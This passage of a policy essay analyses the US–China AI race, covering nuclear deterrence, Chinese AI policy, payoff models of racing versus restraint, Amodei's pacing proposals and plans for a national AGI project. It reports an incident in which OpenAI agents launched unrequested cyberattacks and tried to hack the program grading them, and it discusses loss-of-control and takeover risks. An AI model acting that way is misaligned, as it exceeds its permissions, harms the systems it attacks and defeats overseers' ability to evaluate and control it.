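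All of this makes a permanent lead unlikely, but a temporary lead can still matter if its holder acts in time. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The United States did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, though some Americans wanted it to. A government with a brief lead in AI would also have to choose whether to use it to stop its rivals from catching up, and those rivals would know that.

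### Why nuclear weapons might still deter

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by using sensors to find submarines and interceptors to stop missiles. The political scientist James Fearon considers this very unlikely. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND.

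Fearon argues that before 1945 an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the larger and richer country usually had the upper hand. With nuclear missiles, a country can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the stakes. So even an enormous AI-driven economy would not let the United States or China conquer the other.

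A country with AGI could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The rival could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random, for example by tossing a coin in a closed room, which AI can't predict. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are already not networked.

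Defence is harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Worry about American missile defence has already contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

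People who believe in a decisive advantage can always imagine an AI that overcomes the latest countermeasure. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He accepts that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat deterrence, but says that a country facing one would have more serious problems than its missiles. His comparison is a fair criticism of how they argue, but countermeasures take years to build, and Fearon grants that how quickly countries build them would depend on politics and organisation. A country that took only a few months to improve its ability to strike first might get ahead of countermeasures for a while.

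Fearon also limits his argument to attempts to conquer nuclear powers or coerce them over vital interests. AGI might help an army seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities for. He mentions Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a lead in AI could matter a great deal to them even if the United States and China still deterred each other.

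A false belief in decisive advantage is dangerous too. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A government might attack because it fears its rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if the rival could never do that.

### What Beijing is trying to build

Most of China's published AI policy is about getting industries to adopt AI, whereas the race narrative assumes that China wants to reach AGI first. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued in August 2025, urges almost every industry to adopt AI faster between 2025 and 2035. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. MERICS treats these figures as aspirations, but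 more detailed plans exist for particular industries and provinces. One for manufacturing, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 model companies that others can imitate. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, also reads the national policy as a plan to spread AI through the economy.

The newsletter High Capacity reports that China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once in passing, that the 2025 policy does not refer to it directly, and that Xi Jinping did not bring it up at a Politburo study session on AI.

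The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disputes this reading. It argues that Beijing wants both adoption and AGI, and that the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Official language has since moved toward AGI. In March 2026, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* described the new five-year plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan mentioned it in passing, so "first" is debatable, but a five-year plan carries more weight.

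Beijing's policy on chips is better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than what it says. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government made its companies ask permission to buy it, and that remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested Nvidia had sold none. A government that expected AGI in two years, and thought the first country to build it would win for good, would probably have bought every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have preferred to protect its own chip industry, which makes sense in a contest that lasts for decades. But it could change its mind quickly, and a manufacturing policy would not reveal a secret AGI programme. The public record supports the view that China is competing hard in AI much more strongly than the view that it is racing to build AGI.

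### What changes if AI improves itself

The most serious reply to Ding is that electricity, steam engines, computers and submarines did not improve themselves, so their history may be a poor guide to a technology that can do research. AI that could replace skilled researchers might produce in months the inventions that once took decades. It might also do much of the adapting that slowed the spread of electricity, by redesigning factories, writing training manuals and doing the work of engineers whom an army could not recruit. Ding grants that recursive self-improvement could speed up both progress and adoption, but he answers mainly with the example of the three OpenAI engineers and their Fridays. One reader commented under his post that, apart from one sentence, it dismissed the possibility, and called this an analytical mistake.

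In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer by 2027. Much AI research is done on a computer, so if he is right, AI could soon do much of that research. He also argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had a long time to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction. Ding, however, would expect armies to adapt more slowly than the models improve.

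Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns from AI self-improvement, since developers so far have had to multiply a model's computing power to get each further step of improvement. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow everyone down. China would have an advantage in electricity, since by Graylin's count it builds more new generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Arbel and Tokson argue that a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential growth.

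How much a lead in AI matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that two countries' AI improves at the same speed and one country is three months ahead. If AI research output doubles every year, the leader produces about 19% more than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader produces eight times as much. A 19% lead is an ordinary commercial advantage, but an eightfold lead might decide a war, provided that factories and armies could keep up with the research.

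Graylin puts the distance between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. American companies have not been able to stay a year ahead, even though they have far more computing power and Washington has restricted chip sales to China for four years. This is strong evidence against the idea that a lead is easy to keep. Anthropic would reply that Chinese companies got around the controls, and that the United States should enforce them because the lead is so small.

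Nobody knows yet which doubling time is closer to the truth. Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead, because a laboratory can use a model for its own research before releasing it. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. By Kahl's figures for computing power, American companies could run about seven times as many AI researchers as Chinese companies, even if the models were equally good. The advantage in chips might therefore matter more than the advantage in models if AI systems begin improving themselves.

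Fast self-improvement by AI would still not settle whether nuclear deterrence holds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that if AI improves slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and if the improvement takes months to years, China will probably notice and respond. Only a very sudden jump would take China by surprise, and steady progress so far makes such a jump less likely. Even then, the United States would have to build the interceptors and submarine-hunting drones needed to counter China's nuclear forces. The second premise is therefore plausible if it means that a lead in AI shifts power, especially over countries without nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage over China would also require research to speed up faster than secrets leak, and factories to speed up along with it.

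### When the urgency would be cover

If Ding, Kahl, and Arbel and Tokson are right, the United States has time to delay a model for a few months of safety tests without losing much national power. It would also gain more from training engineers and modernising its electricity grid than from being first to AGI. Exempting AI companies from ordinary rules because of an emergency would then be functional cover, since the exemption would help the companies and do little for democracy. Ding accuses Anthropic of using a state of emergency for its own purposes, and adds that many of the experts who could have criticised the paper now work for the company or hope to. The charge would not apply to every policy, since limits on chip sales might still help democracies in a contest that lasted decades, as Kahl believes.

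If the forecasts of fast self-improvement are right, the urgency is real and the companies' profits would prove little. Critics would have to show that the policy failed by its own standards, for instance because it gave the lead to people whom no court or legislature could restrain.

Advocates should at least ask for policies that fit their own forecasts. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and asks Washington to withhold chips from China, which is consistent whether or not the forecast is correct. Several of Trump's advisers thought AGI was far off, yet the administration cited a race for global dominance as a reason to remove regulation. This is inconsistent, because if AGI is decades away, there is plenty of time to regulate it.

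## Whether the framing makes racing look necessary

People who argue over whether a democracy or an autocracy should control superintelligence assume that somebody will be able to control it. Many AI safety researchers doubt this. They argue that if nobody knows how to control such a system, the values of the country that builds it first hardly matter, because the system will pursue its own ends. Racing also leaves a country less time to learn how to keep control.

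People who make this objection can grant most of what Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei believe, including that AGI is near and that a Chinese lead would be terrible. They dispute the fifth premise of the democratic-lead claim, that a lead leaves room for safety.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, whose research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked on AI safety since 2017, answered Amodei's entente strategy in October 2024, the month Amodei proposed it. His argument has four steps:

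1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it goals that suit people.
2. If the West scales up quickly to win, China will do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. An uncontrolled AGI would ruin both sides, so the race has no winner.
4. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to forbid uncontrollable AGI at home.

In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because, he argues, both sides lose as soon as either reaches the finish line.

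Most of Tegmark's evidence concerns the first step. Forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while research on controlling it had made little progress. Much of what companies called alignment only trained models not to say harmful things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged the companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that any company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, since even the loser of the race would want the winner's AI to stay under control.

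He proposes "tool AI" in place of AGI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Governments would license it as they license medicines and aircraft. Regulators expect a jet engine to fail less than about once in a million hours, and the developer of an AGI would have to offer a similar numerical guarantee before building it. Once the United States and China each had such rules, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to adopt them.

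Readers disputed every step of Tegmark's argument in the comments on his essay. Several thought workable plans for controlling AI agents already existed, such as monitoring everything an agent does, or studying a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory before releasing it. Tegmark replied that none of these plans included a numerical estimate of the remaining risk. Others asked why China would hold back if the West did, or pointed out that a government could license consumer products while secretly building AGI for its army. As computing gets cheaper, dangerous training runs might eventually fit on home computers, and no state could prevent that without extreme surveillance. The definition of tool AI also assumes a way to tell whether people can control a given system, which engineers still have to work out.

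In the most damaging reply, which concerned the third step, one reader argued that a government might sensibly race even if it saw a substantial risk of an AI takeover. The choice would depend on how large that risk was, how bad a Chinese AGI under Chinese control would be, and how likely China was to race anyway. Tegmark's essay covers the first at length but says little about the other two. He answered a similar point by saying that even someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it, since both powers could keep their nuclear stand-off and make do with tool AI. That is a good reason for both to stop, but it doesn't settle what one should do if the other continues.

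Another reader noticed that the two fears are connected, because a permanent AI dictatorship requires that people keep control of AI. Its probability is therefore the chance that they keep control multiplied by the chance of dictatorship if they do. Suppose two people both put the second figure at 50%, but one thinks there is a 90% chance that people keep control and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. The first would put the risk of dictatorship at 45% and the second at 5%. They disagree about whether AI can be kept under control, which is an engineering question, though they may appear to disagree about China.

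### A worked example

A simple game illustrates how much depends on these estimates. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. One of them values the outcomes at 5 if it races alone, 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while its rival races. These values are invented to show how the country's best choice changes when the values do.

On these figures, the country should race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so they end up in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 2 although both could have had 4 by holding back.

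Suppose a country racing alone has a chance *r* of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *r*), which falls below 4 once *r* exceeds 20% and is 3 when *r* is 40%.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with no risk of losing control | 5 | 2 |
| Race, with a 40% risk when racing alone | 3 | 2 |

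The value of 2 for racing together already allows for accidents. The two countries now face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint but should race if it expects the other to race. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half.

Describing the contest as democracy against autocracy changes the numbers. Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991" raises the prize for racing alone. If the prize is 8 instead of 5, racing alone is worth 4.8 even with a 40% risk of losing control, and the country should race whatever its rival does. Warnings of permanent dictatorship lower the value of being left behind. If that value falls from 1 to 0, the country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival will too. If it falls to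 −2, the required chance rises to four-fifths. Calling the rival untrustworthy lowers the estimate of *q*, the chance that it will hold back. Even with the original payoffs, a fall from 60% to 30% makes racing the better choice.

Any of these changes might be accurate, but it is a mistake to revise the prize and the trust while leaving out the risk of an accident. A politician who talks only about dominance is in effect treating that risk, *r*, as zero.

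*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* quotes Amodei's description of China as "currently autocratic" and a "high-tech surveillance state", which is part of his case for helping the United States stay ahead. How a government treats its own citizens is weak evidence of whether it would keep an agreement with a rival. The Soviet Union, also a dictatorship, destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that allowed American inspectors in. It secretly broke an earlier treaty against biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections. Inspections probably explain much of the difference.

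Chinese officials also hear this language. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so an official who reads that democracies hope for an eternal 1991 has reason to fear being left behind. Beijing then becomes more likely to race, which Washington takes as proof that it was right to expect a race. The Chinese participant at the Shanghai conference described an early stage of this process, saying it was harder to argue for guardrails after the White House published its AI Action Plan.

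### The dangers of racing for a decisive advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest argument that a race would be a trust dilemma. Their title refers to the Manhattan Project, which a congressional commission had just recommended as the model for an American AGI programme. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that a race would be extremely dangerous for these same reasons.

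An American race to superintelligence could start a war. If Beijing believed that the project would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but construction on that scale would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no margin for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

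A race for a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. Slow progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability. That gives engineers the least time to adapt their methods of control. If they lost control of a system that could defeat China's armed forces, it could presumably defeat America's too.

Even a superintelligence under human control could end American democracy. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require the builders to work quickly and in secret, without asking the public. Premise 4 relies on democratic institutions to restrain whoever holds the lead, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that those institutions would survive a victory in the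 race.

Their argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is weaker against Colin Kahl, who wants an American lead in a long competition and expects nobody to win outright. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, winning the race would bring a smaller advantage, and China would have less reason to attack.

In Katzke and Futerman's version of the game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the threshold is low because they value joint restraint so highly, and a government that valued it at 4 would want much stronger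 assurance.

They also give an example that favours racing. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build. An agreement would change its mind only if it brought the 20% below 10%, which depends on whether inspectors could make a Chinese project that unlikely.

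Arms inspections are hard to design because an inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. They work best when a technology's military version looks different from its civilian one and the economy doesn't depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous new data centres and nobody uses it yet. Their argument was more convincing in 2024. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, at the same companies that sell chatbots and coding assistants. An inspector who found a giant data centre would still have to work out whether it was being used to serve customers or to train the next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder.

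### How much cooperation has to achieve

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrive at the trust dilemma by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, a country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for both racing to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks further. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one-third.

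They ask readers to attend to the order of the outcomes and not the exact numbers, but even by that order, racing was never worse than holding back before the last change. The two were equal if the rival held back, at 3 each, and racing was better if the rival raced, at 1 against 0. So the conclusion depends on cooperation bringing large benefits, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence. They count the risk of catastrophe only when both countries race, although a country that races alone can lose control too. A modest deduction for that risk would have made joint restraint the better outcome before the last change, and the argument would have relied less on the benefits of cooperation.

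Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more persuasive about why speed harms safety research. Supporters of racing argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing down would also slow safety work. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour also does little good if the race keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails. And technical alignment would prevent only one of the five catastrophes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. It would not by itself stop a malicious group from misusing an obedient system, a rival from starting a preventive war, or societies from gradually handing their decisions to machines. Those dangers call for laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate however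 good the models are.

They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. But few hawks need certainty to favor racing. Under the final set of payoffs, a government should race if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above two-thirds, and many in Washington would put it higher than that.

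### Whether tyranny is worse than the accident

A defender of the democratic-lead claim can accept all of this arithmetic and still choose to race, believing that permanent dictatorship would be about as bad as losing control. Some people held a similar view in the Cold War, when they said it was "better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

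Compton's view has an obvious advantage, since people may one day overthrow a dictatorship, while extinction is permanent by definition. Aschenbrenner would reply that robot police could make a dictatorship permanent too. That is possible, but it is a forecast about politics over centuries, so a government should need strong evidence before it treats dictatorship as being as bad as extinction.

Tegmark argues that people who want to rush to AGI in democracy's name are hypocritical if they care so little whether the public agrees to the risk. He was replying to a reader who doubted that a global referendum on replacing humanity with machines would settle much, since seventeenth-century voters might have stopped the industrial revolution. The reader's point about referendums is fair, but the industrial revolution didn't threaten to kill everyone. A government that risks human survival to protect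 self-government should at least tell its citizens how large the risk is.

The other defence is Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a long lead on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, replies that this plan assumes a great deal. China must not attack before the United States succeeds, and afterwards the United States must either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it with bearable losses. The American government must also want to spend its lead on safety, and the paper found little sign that the Trump administration did.

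Rendall and his co-authors also observe that governments can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. This is a bigger problem for the plan than they suggest. A president asked to stop for six months would have to believe that the lead was longer than that, relying on companies and spies who might disagree. Stopping near the end of the race would be very hard for someone who distrusted China enough to start it.

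### Amodei's case for slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei thought it untenable to slow AI substantially. He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. By September he had changed his mind about slowing, though not about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

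Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He said that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

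The incident is better evidence for Tegmark's first step than anything he had in 2024. It shows that developers at a leading company could temporarily lose control of agents, but it doesn't show that they could never have regained it or that the problem has no solution. Amodei draws a more hopeful conclusion. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

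His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
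3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Karpf, who objected to Anthropic's influence over the first step, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal.

Amodei separates the second step from the third because the two involve different kinds of trust. American companies also face a trust dilemma, since each might slow down if it knew the others would. But a legislature can pass a law that binds all of them, evaluators can report a company that breaks it, and courts can impose penalties. No such authority exists over the American and Chinese governments. Separating the steps also lets the democracies begin without China's consent, while export controls protect their lead.

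*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute's comment on Amodei's earlier policy proposals, identifies two weaknesses in starting with such a coalition. A coalition that claims authority because it is democratic weakens that claim when it writes rules that other countries had no part in making. It also can't contain risks as large as those Amodei describes, because a Chinese system that escaped control would threaten Americans too.

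Amodei wants an extra year or two, and says that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. But a lead of a few months would disappear if American companies delayed by a year and Chinese companies didn't.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes American legislation based on five principles. The law would require companies to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced AI more generally. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China down. He supports three bills intended to do so, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.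 Export controls would thus achieve part of what a treaty would if Beijing were willing to sign one, provided that Chinese progress depends on foreign chips.

Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. These commitments would conflict if the evidence of danger became overwhelming while Chinese companies were still building AI. The safety objection implies that Anthropic should stop in that case, because building AI first would bring no benefit.

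Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who welcomes most of the legislative proposals, objects that Anthropic is itself racing. Amodei wants the company to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad bargain because he thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. He adds that, on Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

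Still, these essays count against the charge that Amodei uses democracy merely as cover for speed. A company that wanted only speed would be unlikely to ask for a legal limit on how fast it could develop AI, although a leading company has something to gain from a rule that preserves its lead.

### The reply from the hawks

Donald Trump responded to the September essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) gave an argument for this position in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks a country can win either by producing the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would damage America's chances of both.

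Leavy makes a good point about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei wants somebody to be able to withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can withdraw a model that is already on a million computers. Such rules would discourage American companies from releasing open models, while developers around the world are already adopting Chinese ones. Leavy cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. This is a real drawback of Amodei's plan, because it would weaken American influence in poorer countries, which Anthropic itself fears losing to China. But a dangerous open model is so hard to deal with because nobody can recall it.

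Leavy's other route to victory assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would control it. In the worked example, this means setting *r* to zero. A hawk who thinks the accident risk is only 5% could make a respectable case for racing on the original payoffs, since racing alone would still be worth 4.75. The argument would then depend on evidence about AI systems, including the incident with OpenAI's agents.

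### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The payoffs in these games are guesses, but the two governments' behavior can be observed. The United States and China held a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026 (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). That month, Trump also hosted a Chinese state visit, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Statements in Shenzhen in November covered minimum guardrails for AI and human involvement in military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

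These talks are evidence against the most pessimistic form of the race narrative, in which an autocracy will not cooperate on AI at all. They are also hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that there is "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI.

These measures are much weaker evidence that either side would slow down, because a government that fully intended to race could accept all of them. A hotline helps both countries survive an accident but doesn't delay anyone's next model. Guardrails without inspectors depend on each side's good faith, and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions limits how armies use AI, not how quickly companies develop it. Rendall and his co-authors explain that even bitter rivals might cooperate to this extent because no state wants its enemy to lose control of a dangerous weapon. For that reason, the United States gave the Soviet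 Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear warheads, though both countries went on building warheads.

A real test of the trust dilemma would require each side to make a concession that only a government willing to hold back would make, such as announcing its largest training runs in advance or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. If Beijing refused such an offer from Washington, that would be good evidence for the hawks, but unless Washington makes one, their prediction that Beijing would refuse remains an assumption.

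Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both hold that the United States bargains best from a large lead. The 2026 talks took place when the best American models were only months ahead. Washington might have won larger concessions with a larger lead, but it did not need one to start talking.

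## Proposals for a national AGI Manhattan Project

The most direct way to act on the claim that democracies should lead in AI would be for the American government to build AGI itself or take charge of the companies building it. Supporters usually compare such an effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. No national AGI project is publicly known to exist as of December 2026, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a congressional commission and a left-wing journalist have each called for some version of one, for very different reasons.

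### Aschenbrenner's design

Aschenbrenner's version, in section IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", is mainly a forecast. He thinks a government project is inevitable once officials understand what AI can do, and expects one to be under way by 2028.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud providers, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not need to own the companies. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders, because even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Private companies would later develop most civilian uses,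 as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

He also wants two circles of foreign partners. Close democratic allies would help build superintelligence. A wider group, including some countries that are not democracies, would share its peaceful benefits, and America would promise not to use it to attack them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects.

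Much of his case has little to do with China. He thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he finds that as unacceptable as letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a year in which the situation changed every week. He is also not confident that a government project would be competent, but he considers the alternative worse.

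### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the idea the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before anyone else's. Neither measure concerns safety. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy.

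The Commission left even the project's goal unclear. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A project might meet the first standard years before the second.

The Commission's full report is 793 pages long but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that America race to build it. The Commission documented China's wish to lead the world in AI, but did not show that China was trying to reach AGI first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, which is a reason to ask for his evidence but does not prove him wrong.

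Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, gave Axios (2025) a different justification. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. This is a sensible reason to improve intelligence or laboratory security, but a poor one for announcing a race that China might then join. Asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", which doesn't address whether anyone could control AGI.

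Congress did not create the project. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal legislation on AI since ChatGPT has been part of the annual defence bill, and the bill enacted in December 2025 took a much smaller step. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 2026 that would meet quarterly, study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold add that senior officials on the committee will write policy for evaluating advanced AI and AGI and for reducing the risks. The Commission's recommendation had left out these risks.

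### What the government has built instead

The Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched in November 2025, has different aims from these proposals, but the White House also compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It connects AI models with the Department of Energy's supercomputers and laboratories to speed up scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects by July 2026.

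Those projects look more like a large round of research grants than a race to AGI. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme, the department chose them from more than 5,000 applications in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, using AI that can read papers, propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate equipment. But the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents Genesis under the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

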